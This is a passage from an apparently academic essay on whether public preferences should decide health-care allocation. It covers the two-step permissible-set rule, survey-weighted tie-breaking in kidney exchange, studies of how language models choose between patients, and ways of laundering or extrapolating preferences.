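An economist could reply that a formula with fixed weights would rank any two plans. Herlitz agrees, but he warns against using a formula whose weights nobody can justify. A health service that applied such a formula year after year might systematically disadvantage some group without anyone noticing or intending it.

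In the broadest sense, two options are morally equivalent if reasonable people disagree about which is better, even if one side is right. Persad, for example, thinks his own system is best but considers those of many of his critics reasonable.

| Meaning | Example | What the public could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | Two patients with identical prospects | Very little, because any relevant difference breaks the tie |
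| No common measure | More total health or more help for the sickest | Many decisions about how to divide a budget |
| Reasonable disagreement | How much priority to give very young children over adolescents | Most disputed questions about priority |

The more broadly "morally equivalent" is defined, the greater the risk of discrimination. Ethicists disagree about whether a hospital may save one patient rather than another because a disability lowers the other's quality of life. If their disagreement made both answers acceptable, the public could decide whether disabled people get less treatment. But disagreement among thoughtful people is not enough to make an option acceptable. Educated Americans once disagreed about slavery, and their disagreement did not make slavery permissible. Anyone who uses the broadest definition therefore needs a test of which disagreements are reasonable.

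### The two-step rule

The argument leads to a rule with two steps:

1. Find the permissible set. Start with every feasible option, remove those that violate a moral or legal limit, and then remove any that is morally worse than another option still on the list.
2. Choose the option in the permissible set that the public ranks highest.

If F is the list of feasible options that violate no limit, the permissible set is

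P = {x in F : no y in F is morally better than x}

The economist Amartya Sen calls such options "maximal", meaning that no alternative is better. If an agency can choose plan A, plan B or an improved plan A with one extra QALY, the original plan A is not maximal because the improved version is better, but plan B and the improved plan A both are.

The two-step rule removes impermissible options before considering public support, so it excludes them even if everyone wants them. An agency that instead added points for popularity to points for moral merit would adopt an unfair option if enough people supported it.

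Sen considers it permissible to choose any maximal option. Herlitz disagrees because he thinks a decision that affects many people needs further justification. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that people can create a reason for themselves by committing to something, but only when their existing reasons do not settle what to do. For example, a society could commit itself to solidarity with the weak, and would then have a reason to choose plan B.

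For Herlitz, citizens must make such a commitment knowingly, through elections or other democratic institutions, after a public debate about what kind of society they want. An ordinary survey would not count. Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social Choice, Nondeterminacy, and Public Reasoning*, likewise rely on public deliberation once independent criteria have eliminated ineligible options. Herlitz says societies have not yet made these commitments, so by this standard few if any health services can carry out the second step today. A survey can at most suggest which commitment people would make.

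Prejudice can also affect the second step, even after the first has removed every discriminatory option. Suppose the extra QALY in the improved plan A comes from treating an immigrant, and the public therefore ranks the original plan A first, plan B second and the improved plan A last. If all three are available, the first step removes the original plan A and the public chooses plan B. If the improved plan A is unavailable, the public chooses the original plan A. Adding an option that helps one more patient therefore moves the whole budget from plan A to plan B, because the public dislikes that patient.

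This violates Basic Contraction Consistency, the principle that an option chosen from a list should still be chosen after other options drop off. Herlitz (2019) showed that two-step methods risk violating this principle, and suggested restricting what may serve as the second criterion. One restriction that would work here is to count a public ranking only if it never places an option above a morally better one. The ranking in the example places the original plan A above the improved version, so the agency would not count it.

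### Why equal outcomes are not enough

The two-step rule can still produce discrimination if the options on the list are outcomes. In the ventilator case, "save the native-born patient" and "save the immigrant" are both permissible, so the majority's preference would decide between them, which would bring back the criterion that the second step excludes.

A hospital may save a native-born patient because he won a coin toss, but not because he was born in the country. Options are therefore morally equivalent only if both their results and the criteria used to reach them are acceptable. The public should be asked to choose among rules for selecting patients rather than among the patients themselves.

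Persad allows a hospital to draw lots using any socially insignificant fact, such as the day of the week on which a patient was born. People control neither the weekday nor the country of their birth, and neither affects how much a ventilator would help these two patients. But people born on a Tuesday are not a social group that others look down on, and using the weekday would not imply that anyone was a lesser citizen.

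The difference becomes clear when the same choice arises many times. Suppose it arises 100 times, and each time the ventilator saves the patient who gets it:

| Rule | Native-born patients saved | Immigrants saved | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born patient first | 100 | 0 | No |
| Immigrant first | 0 | 100 | No |
| Coin toss | About 50 | About 50 | Yes |
| Lottery by weekday of birth | About 50 | About 50 | Yes |
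| First come, first served | Depends on who arrives first | Depends on who arrives first | Only if everyone has a fair chance to arrive in time |

Every rule saves 100 people, so a comparison of total benefits would not reveal that two of the rules are discriminatory.

The developers should therefore ask the 100 respondents which rule to use rather than which patient to save. This fits the distinction between choosing rules and making choices within rules, which Rogowski and John take from constitutional economics. They regard decisions about what a health system covers as choices of rules, and think that the average of people's choices within rules can be the wrong thing to study.

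Suppose 70 respondents prefer first come, first served and 30 prefer a coin toss. The hospital may follow the 70 only if it can deal with the faults Persad finds in queues, which disadvantage people who cannot spare the time to wait and those who die waiting. If immigrants tend to reach the hospital later, perhaps because they live further away, they will get fewer ventilators under first come, first served. Respondents might even choose the rule for that reason.

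### Objections to breaking ties

Some philosophers think public preferences should not break ties. In *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, Jølstad and Gustavsson discuss a proposal to let personal responsibility decide which of two patients gets a liver when they are equal in medical need and waiting time. If one patient had waited slightly longer, responsibility would not count. Jølstad and Gustavsson see no good reason why a factor that matters should count only in a tie. They would either give it a small weight in every decision or leave it out.

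The same objection applies to public preferences. In *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, Gustavsson and Lindblom (2023) expect that people who want the public to break ties will appeal to the value of democracy. They ask why democracy has such a modest role if it is so valuable.

Chang's idea about commitments suggests that some decisions create a reason only where there was no sufficient reason before. Once a country has decided that everyone should drive on the left, drivers have a decisive reason to keep left, although neither side was better to begin with. A vote can settle which side to use, but popular support for drunk driving is no reason at all to allow it. Public preferences about health care could work in the same way. They would also have more than a modest role if the options in many important choices lacked a common measure.

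Jølstad and Gustavsson also object that a lottery seems most appropriate when there is a tie. It gives patients with equal claims equal chances, and it ensures that nobody chooses between them on discriminatory grounds. A consideration too weak to matter except in a tie is unlikely to outweigh these advantages.

This objection succeeds when the choice is between two individual patients. A patient's claim to a ventilator does not become stronger because strangers prefer him. The objection is less convincing when a health service chooses between general policies, such as plan A and plan B. Citizens can have good reasons for wanting one kind of health service rather than another, and tossing a coin would ignore those reasons. The public could therefore help to choose the rules, and a lottery could decide between patients whom the rules rank equally. Jølstad and Gustavsson acknowledge, however,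 that people dislike lotteries for life-saving treatment and that doctors might find it distressing to toss a coin.

Critics can also object that exact ties are too rare to matter. According to Jølstad and Gustavsson, that depends on how finely a health service measures the differences between patients. Ties are rare if it compares expected years of good health precisely, but common under guidelines that only sort patients into high and low priority. If a hospital sorts a large number of patients into k equal groups, two patients picked at random have about a 1/k chance of being in the same group, which is 50% with two groups, 5% with 20 and 1% with 100.

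Whoever chooses the number of groups therefore chooses how often the tie-breaker is used. A program that calculated each patient's chance of survival to four decimal places would rarely find a tie, even though doctors could not rely on such small differences. One that used two broad groups would leave half the comparisons to the tie-breaker and ignore differences that might matter. A reasonable compromise is to treat patients as tied when their estimated chances differ by less than the likely error in the estimates.

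The objection that morally equivalent options are rare fails if options can be equivalent because they lack a common measure. Herlitz expects such cases to be common in large budget decisions. A government can divide its health budget in countless ways, most of which are clearly worse than others. The rest tend to be good in different respects, so the choice becomes harder as the government gets closer to the best options.

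Gustavsson and Lindblom also worry about double counting. Ethicists may work out their principles by adjusting principles and judgements about cases to fit each other. If they considered public views in doing so, those views have already helped to create the tie, and using them to break it would count them again. But the views serve first as evidence about which principles are sound, and later as a way of choosing between options that those principles allow. Using them twice is more worrying when they are prejudiced, since the same prejudice could first make a discriminatory option seem acceptable and then get it chosen.

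### Who draws the permissible set

The two-step rule protects minorities only if someone chooses the permissible options well, and experts disagree about which options those are. Persad would exclude any system that gave no priority to younger patients. He considers a 24-year-old who will die within a year worse off than a 74-year-old who will die tomorrow, because living only to 25 is worse than living to 75. Spain's health ministry, which considered age-based priority a violation of human dignity, would exclude every system that Persad allows, and neither would let the public decide whether age should count.

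Persad also excludes treating the sickest first when a shortage will last, although surveys find some public support for it and the philosophers Greg Bognar and Samuel Kerstein defend it. Williams would ask what entitles Persad to exclude it. In response to a proposal that voters should have to give an acceptable ethical justification for their choices, Williams asks who would decide what is acceptable. If experts permit only a few options, they decide nearly everything themselves and consulting the public becomes a formality, but permitting many options may let in discrimination.

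This is a serious difficulty, but letting the public decide everything would not avoid it, because somebody always chooses which options a survey contains. Street and colleagues, for example, set a limit when they left ethnicity and disability out of their experiment on who should get the last intensive-care bed. The two-step rule at least requires people to set the limits openly, so that others can challenge them.

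A public body could start with the four aims that Persad finds in the ethics of allocation: doing the most good, treating people equally, helping the worst off, and promoting or rewarding usefulness. Where two patients have the same prospects, none of these aims supports choosing by birthplace, so excluding birthplace does not require taking sides between ethical theories. Age is different because doing the most good and helping the worst off can favour the young, while equal treatment does not. The public body could reasonably let the public decide how much priority to give the young.

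The test has a less comfortable result for disability, because it would let the public give disabled patients lower priority. At least one of the four aims supports doing so, since saving the patient who can expect more QALYs does the most good by one common measure. Ruling that option out requires an argument for a further limit, perhaps based on double jeopardy. If that argument is sound, it holds whether or not the public agrees.

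## Public preferences as tie-breakers in kidney exchange

Computer scientists have tested a limited form of deference to public preferences in simulations of kidney exchange, where a computer program already decides who receives which kidney. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses public preferences only to choose among plans that reach that number.

### How kidney exchange works

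Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but is incompatible, often because of blood type. Type O donors can give to anyone, type A donors to patients with type A or AB, type B donors to patients with type B or AB, and type AB donors only to patients with type AB. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors. Two patients can both have a transplant if each patient's donor is compatible with the other patient.

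Larger groups can swap in a cycle, in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient. Surgeons do all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once his own patient had a kidney. Exchanges therefore limit cycles to a few pairs, typically two to four. A chain starts when a donor with no patient of his own gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's donor then gives to another patient, and so on.

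Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, set out the standard way to choose among the possible cycles and chains. Let x_c be 1 if the exchange carries out cycle or chain c, and 0 if it does not, and let w_c be the value of c. The program picks the x's that maximise

Σ w_c x_c

on condition that no pair takes part in more than one cycle or chain. If every transplant has a value of 1, this gives the largest possible number of transplants. The problem is NP-hard once cycles can include three pairs, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and elsewhere rely on specialised software.

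Most exchanges give some transplants extra weight. In the United States, a committee set these weights through a process that Freedman and colleagues call opaque and ad hoc. The weights depended on which hospital had registered the patient-donor pair and whether the patient had ever donated an organ, among many other things. So an exchange that doesn't ask the public may still follow somebody's preferences.

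### Larger exchanges and ties

In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, an exchange has four pairs:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | AB |

Suppose patient-donor pairs 1, 2 and 3 can form a cycle in which donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1. Pairs 1 and 4 can also swap with each other. Pair 1 cannot do both, and the program always picks the three-way cycle because it saves one more person. It would do so even if patient 4 were 30 and patients 2 and 3 were both 70-year-old heavy drinkers. Freedman and colleagues had only asked people to choose between single patients, and thought it wrong to use the answers to choose between saving two patients and saving three.

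In the other example, one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, while two patients have type B blood and type A donors. The type A patient's pair can swap with either of the others. Either swap gives two transplants and leaves one type B patient waiting. Standard software picks one for reasons unrelated to the patients, such as how its programmers wrote it.

Freedman and colleagues' program breaks such ties by solving the problem twice. It first counts every transplant equally and finds Q, the largest possible number of transplants. It then gives each patient a weight based on a public survey and looks for the plan with the highest total weight among those with Q transplants.

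### Which traits people would count

The researchers let the public choose the traits too. Between autumn 2016 and summer 2017 they asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four traits that a policy on kidneys morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They set aside traits that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility, and kept the categories that more people wanted to include than to exclude:

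| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future life and health | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Only the top three traits went into the next survey. Race was left out because most respondents did not find it acceptable to consider. Age ranked first partly because the instructions gave it as an example of a trait that a policy might consider.

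The researchers then gave each of the three categories two possible descriptions. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had before diagnosis drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs, choosing which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. From these 8,092 choices, the researchers calculated a weight for each patient with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that many reward models are based on.

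| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | In remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | In remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

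Age mattered a great deal but did not always decide the ranking. A 70-year-old who rarely drank and had never had cancer ranked above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer. Respondents also penalized heavy drinking more than skin cancer, which suggests that they were judging conduct as well as health.

The weights predict how often people will prefer one patient to another. The top two patients have weights of 1.000 and 0.236, so people should prefer the first about 81% of the time, or 1 / (1 + 0.236). This does not mean that people think saving the first patient is four times as important, so the researchers also tried weights that kept the same order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993.

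The change can, in principle, alter which plan is chosen. Suppose one plan saves the patients at the top and bottom of the table, and another saves those in second and third place. The first plan scores higher under the original weights, by 1.003 to 0.339, while the second scores higher under the evenly spaced ones, by 1.997 to 1.993. But in the simulations the two sets of weights gave very similar results, so the order of the patients mattered far more than the size of the gaps between their weights.

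### Who gains and who loses

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the standard program and 20 times with theirs. Pairs joined and left the pool each day, and half of the planned transplants fell through, as many do in real exchanges. Both programs found transplants for about 61.7% of pairs. The results could have differed, because choosing one patient over another today changes who is left to match tomorrow.

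The standard program matched about 62% of patients of every kind. When the survey weights were used to break ties, patients at the top of the table were nearly twice as likely to get a kidney as those at the bottom. Ties were common enough for the effects of these small decisions to add up.

Almost all of the effect fell on pairs whose blood types are hard to match, meaning that the patient has type O, the donor has type AB, or both. A type O patient can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, and such donors are scarce in an exchange because they can usually give directly to the person they want to help. A type AB donor can give only to type AB patients. These pairs compete for few possible matches, so their chances rose or fell sharply with the weight given to the patient. The other pairs did about equally well under both programs.

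So when the public's preferences break ties, a 70-year-old heavy drinker in an easily matched pair loses almost nothing, while a similar patient with type O blood, who already had the worst chances, loses a lot. The gap between favoured and disfavoured patients in hard-to-match pairs must also be wider than the overall ratio of nearly two to one, since there was hardly any gap among the rest. Freedman and colleagues don't say whether this counts for or against using such weights.

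### A moral limit set by survey

Even if the public strongly dislikes a group of patients, its preferences cannot reduce the number of transplants the program arranges on a given day. In that respect the program follows the two-step rule, in which public preferences decide only among permissible options.

Freedman and colleagues' procedure departs from the rule by letting the public, rather than moral argument, decide which traits are permissible. It excluded race because respondents disapproved of using it, and would have included race if most had approved. Criminal record passed the test, by nine mentions to four, and was left out of the next survey only because few people had thought of it.

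The procedure also allowed age and past drinking to be considered, although ethicists disagree about both. A count of 80 to 10 does not settle whether an exchange may consider age. Leaving out race doesn't remove all racial bias, since other traits can act as proxies for race. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that subtle and hidden forms of bias remain possible.

Two plans with equal numbers of transplants may not be morally equivalent, since one may add many more years of life than the other. The survey weights mix reasons like this with disapproval of drinkers, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the totals.

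Freedman and colleagues present their work as a demonstration and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their respondents may not have been representative, and had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set any real weights. That would improve the evidence, but somebody would still have to decide which traits to rule out before asking these groups for their views.

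### Allowing for disagreement

A single set of weights also hides disagreement among the 289 respondents. The top-ranked patient lost 6% of comparisons, yet a program using those weights always ranks that patient first. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same answers to estimate how opinions vary across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the simulated exchange, Freedman's program draws a set of preferences at random from that range, without consulting the donor, and uses it to rank the patients who could receive the donor's kidney.

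Freedman ran 50 simulations of each of three programs and recorded each recipient's position in the randomly drawn ranking of the eight kinds of patient, from 1 (best liked) to 8 (least liked). The median position was 3.24 with varied preferences, 3.66 with a single set of weights, and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. All three programs matched about 62% of patients.

The better score is not very surprising, because the new program is designed to match the same rankings that the score is based on. With a single set of weights, the patients at the top of the table almost always got a kidney. With the new program's varied preferences, they still did best, but the differences between patients were smaller, because the program sometimes drew the preferences of someone who ranked the patients differently.

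This resembles following a randomly chosen respondent, and it likewise gives prejudiced minorities their share of influence along with generous ones.

### When people would rather toss a coin

Respondents in Freedman and colleagues' survey had to choose a patient every time. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 15 choices between kidney patients to two groups of about 60 people each. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also opt for a coin toss.

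People who were allowed to toss a coin did so in 275 of 930 answers, about 30%. In one of the 15 cases, people who had to choose favoured one patient by 54 to 6, which looks nearly unanimous. Among those who could toss a coin, 22 chose that patient, 5 chose the other and 35 preferred the coin toss.

The results do not fit the explanation that people choose a coin toss when they think two patients are equally deserving, and pick at random when a toss is not available. People who had to choose picked the more popular patient 83% of the time. Among those who could toss a coin, the figure was 89% excluding tosses and 77% counting each toss as half a vote for each patient. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant.

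In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues gave 40 choices each to two groups of 132 people and tested several explanations for indecision. No single explanation fitted everyone. Some people seemed to toss a coin when the patients were similar, and others when both had a strong claim.

These results matter for tie-breaking because the order of the weights largely determines who gets a kidney. McElfresh and colleagues found that when patients differed by a single drink, people forced to choose overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less, but most preferred a coin toss when offered one. A program built on the forced choices would give the lighter drinker priority every time. Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing one drink a month with five a day, but they say a real exchange would need finer categories. 
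Those categories would bring the problem back. An exchange could address this by including a coin toss as a survey option and holding a lottery wherever most people chose it.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

Most surveys include each question only once, so their results don't show whether an answer reflects a settled view or a passing one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their traits shown in a different order. They ran the study twice, and analysed answers from 19 people the first time and 52 the second.

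Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy. Over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and people almost never changed their minds. In one of the other three, which were meant to be hard, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, was underweight, had one elderly dependant, had waited five years and could work 20 hours a week after the transplant. The second would gain 20 years, was obese, had no dependants, had waited three years and could work 40 hours a week.

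In the second study, people departed from their usual answer to the hard pairs between 12% and 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six pairs. Carelessness does not seem to be the reason, since people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They were less consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

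Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate computer model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time on average, and models of different people about 73%. Some disagreement would occur even if a person's views stayed the same, because 60 answers are too few to pin them down. But models trained on answers the researchers generated from a fixed rule agreed about 89% of the time, so people seem to have changed how they decided between sessions.

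Changes of mind affect an average over hundreds of people less than a model of one person, because they partly cancel out. They would hardly affect the top and bottom of Freedman and colleagues' ranking, where opinion was lopsided, but they could decide close cases. The first patient in the hard example won 52.9% of the answers, and a survey on another day might well have favoured the second. An exchange that gave one kind of patient permanent priority on such a narrow margin would be odd, when a lottery would treat both equally without reducing the number of transplants.

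### The reasons behind the answers

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024. They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys, to say which traits should count, and to think aloud while choosing one patient from each of three pairs.

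Almost everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without being prompted, and almost everyone said age was relevant. But some worried about discriminating against older patients, and two suggested giving lower priority only to patients who were much older than the others. Opinions on lifestyle and criminal records were more divided. A few people wanted to give little or no weight to traits that seemed unfair to consider, or to use them only to break ties.

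People who agreed that drinking should count had different reasons. Some thought it showed whether a patient would look after the new kidney, while others wanted to hold patients responsible for their past drinking. Both groups choose the lighter drinker in a paired comparison, but an exchange should treat their reasons differently. Doctors can check whether past drinking predicts transplant failure, and if it does not, the first group has no reason left to count it. The second group's reason is a moral claim about blame, which medical evidence cannot settle.

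The interviews also cast doubt on how researchers turn answers into weights. Freedman's model with varied preferences, for example, adds up a separate weight for each trait. Half of the interviewees used cut-offs or otherwise treated a trait in a way that simple addition cannot capture. One thought it mattered whether a patient had dependent children, but not whether there were one or two, because losing a parent was terrible in either case.

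Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about something they had said earlier, such as whether dependants should count, and six were unsure of their judgements. Twenty people are too few to show much about the public as a whole, but their responses suggest that some survey answers would change if respondents had to explain them. Thirteen people thought that AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted hospitals to use it cautiously, and many wanted a human to make the final decision.

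### What language models choose

A hospital could also skip the survey and ask a language model which patient should get the kidney. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 the same 28 pairs that Freedman and colleagues had used, 30 times each. The table shows how often each patient won, for people and for four of the models:

| Patient | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
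|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinker, no cancer | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30, rare drinker, cancer | 77% | 83% | 74% | 81% | 85% |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63% | 60% | 57% | 72% | 43% |
| 70, rare drinker, no cancer | 56% | 58% | 72% | 47% | 68% |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 42% | 29% | 53% | 34% |
| 70, rare drinker, cancer | 36% | 41% | 43% | 31% | 51% |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 24% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 11% |
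| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 7% |

All nine models agreed with people about the top two patients and the bottom two. They differed in how they weighed age against drinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the patients in the same order as people did. DeepSeek-R1 gave nearly all the weight to age, while Llama 3.3 gave nearly all of it to drinking. GPT-4o put drinking ahead of age when the conversation included its earlier answers, but reversed that order when it did not.

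Dickerson and colleagues also used 14 choices from McElfresh and colleagues' work, in which patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. Some models also disagreed about children. Given two 32-year-old non-drinkers, one with one child and the other with two, GPT-4o always chose the parent of two, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the parent of one 92% of the time. When the researchers added the option of a coin toss, the models rarely took it.

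A hospital that used one of these models to break ties would not be deferring to the public, and it would be hard to say whose judgement it was following. Two hospitals with different models could prioritise different patients, and neither could point to a survey, a committee or an argument to support its choice.

Further training makes models' choices more like people's. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's remaining 10. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, correctly predicted 58% of these choices before training and 77% after. When people could also toss a coin, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The trained models started to recommend coin tosses, but over 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a toss.

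A decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, predicted 78% of the choices when people had to pick a patient and 64% when they could toss a coin. It used at most four questions per case and did about as well as the best language model. An exchange that wanted to follow the public could publish such a rule so that patients could see which traits counted against them and object.

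## Correcting preferences before they are counted

Freedman and colleagues' kidney program uses public preferences only to break ties, but those preferences still include a dislike of heavy drinkers. Some economists and philosophers would go further and correct or remove objectionable preferences before counting any.

### Inputs and outputs

A system can correct inputs by changing the answers before they are counted, or restrict outputs by leaving the answers unchanged but refusing certain results or certain criteria for reaching them. The two-step rule restricts outputs, because it rejects "native-born patients first" regardless of why people want it.

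Correcting preferences and restricting outputs can give different answers, because people can want an acceptable result for bad reasons, or a discriminatory one without any ill will. In Dworkin's example, some citizens vote for a swimming pool over a theatre out of contempt for actors. Nobody has grounds to forbid a pool, so restricting outputs would let the vote stand, but removing the contemptuous votes might give the town a theatre. Some people who favour native-born patients over immigrants feel no hostility towards immigrants, so a test for hostility would not exclude their answers.

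Suppose the ventilator survey also asks for reasons, and 25 of the 60 who chose the native-born patient did so because they dislike immigrants. The outcome depends on what the developers do and on how candid those 25 people are:

| What the developers do | Votes for the native-born patient | Votes for the immigrant | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every answer | 60 | 40 | Native-born patient |
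| Remove the 25 hostile answers | 35 | 40 | Immigrant |
| Try to remove them, but all 25 people hide their reason | 60 | 40 | Native-born patient |
| Try to remove them, but 6 of the 25 hide their reason | 41 | 40 | Native-born patient |
| Refuse to choose by birthplace | Not counted | Not counted | Either, by coin toss |

Removing the hostile answers does not give the patients equal chances. Native-born patients, who used to win every time, now always lose, still because of where they were born. A reward model trained on the 75 remaining answers, with equal starting odds and a penalty of 0.1, would recommend the immigrant about 79% of the time.

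### Removing hostile preferences

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi, who proved the theorem about weighted sums of utilities, proposed leaving out of the sum any preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards fellow members of a moral community. Goodwill is a reason to help someone get what he wants for himself, but not to help him hurt somebody else. His other preferences still count in full. The 25 hostile respondents would lose their say over the immigrant's treatment, but if one of them fell ill, his own wish for a ventilator would count as much as anyone's.

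Harsanyi's proposal keeps generous preferences, whereas Dworkin's ban on external preferences would exclude all 100 answers. But Harsanyi's proposal depends on people's motives, which they can hide. Once respondents know that hostile answers do not count, anyone who dislikes immigrants has a reason to say instead that immigrants have paid less tax. The proposal would then exclude only the bigots who are candid. Researchers could guess at motives from answers to other questions, but they would sometimes discard honest answers. Even if they knew everyone's motives, the proposal would not correct the milder favouritism that Chang describes.

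The list of excluded motives also needs interpreting. Members of a mistreated minority may resent the majority's privileges, and Harsanyi's rule excludes resentment. Whether officials should ignore it depends on whether the grievance is justified, which they cannot determine by adding up preferences.

### Preference laundering

The political theorist Robert Goodin gave this kind of correction its usual name, "laundering". In *Laundering preferences* (first published in 1986), Goodin (2010) points out that a theory based only on satisfying people's wants cannot distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging that person's sadism if both give equal satisfaction. Economists and philosophers now use the term for correcting mistaken preferences as well as removing cruel ones.

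Måns Abrahamson, a philosopher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, distinguishes laundering preferences before people give their final answers from laundering them afterwards. Beforehand, researchers can reword questions, arrange discussions, let people practise on repeated choices, or point out answers that seem problematic, but respondents still decide their final answers. Afterwards, researchers can drop inconsistent answers or use a statistical model to replace the part of an answer that looks mistaken. This suits a developer who already has millions of comparisons, but respondents may never learn that somebody changed their answers.

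Some laundering of preferences is uncontroversial. Excluding survey respondents who haven't read the question, for example, doesn't require a theory of justice. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) surveyed the British public about ventilator triage and excluded 317 people who failed attention checks and 34 who answered suspiciously fast, which left 763.

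Removing an answer because it is prejudiced requires a view of what is fair, so whoever decides what is fair can determine the result. For example, whether a developer keeps preferences for saving the young depends on whether they consider age-based priority fair or ageist. Walker and Siegel's dilemma applies here too, since principles good enough to identify bad preferences may be good enough to choose the patient without a survey.

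### Informed preferences

Harsanyi also distinguished the preferences people express from their "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. The argument for using true preferences is that people usually want something because of what they believe about it. A woman who reaches for a glass of poisoned water, thinking it is safe, would not want to drink it if she knew about the poison.

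Abrahamson applies this argument to questions like those in time trade-off interviews. Most people have never considered these choices and do not know how moderate pain, for example, would affect the things they care about.

Researchers can try to inform people before asking for their preferences. Gustavsson and Lindblom describe the deliberative opinion poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Participants answer a survey, read a briefing with arguments on each side, discuss the issue in moderated small groups over a long weekend, and then answer the same survey again. They end up better informed, and their views stop fluctuating at random. In *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care* (2009), McKie, Shrimpton and colleagues held shorter group discussions with 41 people about whether patients who are expensive to treat should have lower priority. After discussion,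 30 of them rejected the most cost-effective principle.

Correcting a mistake can affect a vote more than discarding the mistaken answer. In the earlier example, 15 respondents who had been wrong about immigrants' prospects switched sides, and the immigrant won by 55 to 45. If the hospital had discarded their answers instead, the native-born patient would still have won by 45 to 40.

Information does not remove a dislike that isn't based on a mistake. The organisers also choose which facts to present. A briefing on how much tax immigrants pay could be entirely accurate and still suggest that tax payments should affect who gets a ventilator.

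### Extrapolated preferences

An AI system could also predict what people would want under better conditions, without asking them again. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful system should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, "coherent" because the system would act only where people's predicted wishes largely agreed.

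The argument for correcting preferences first is that the system still starts from people's own aims, not the programmers', but doesn't make one period's prejudices permanent. A system built in 1800 to follow American voters' stated preferences might have protected slavery, while one that extrapolated from those preferences might have predicted that voters would stop supporting slavery if they reflected on it.

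The main objection is that people lose control over what counts as their own view. Suppose the hospital's system predicts that all 60 respondents would choose a coin toss after years of reflection. The prediction may be right, but the respondents have not changed their minds, and nobody can check it by asking them. Someone who reconsiders after a deliberative poll can say so. If the hospital tosses a coin because of the prediction, it is following the developers' model of these people over their objections, which is closer to overriding them than to deferring to them.

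The result also depends on what the designers regard as an improvement. People who know more and think faster are not necessarily less hostile. Designers could specify that the improved people are also more sympathetic, but then they would be building in the moral conclusion themselves.

### Reflective equilibrium

These methods correct preferences using a standard that someone has already chosen. The political philosopher John Rawls described a procedure, now called reflective equilibrium, in which the standard can change too. A person adjusts both general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

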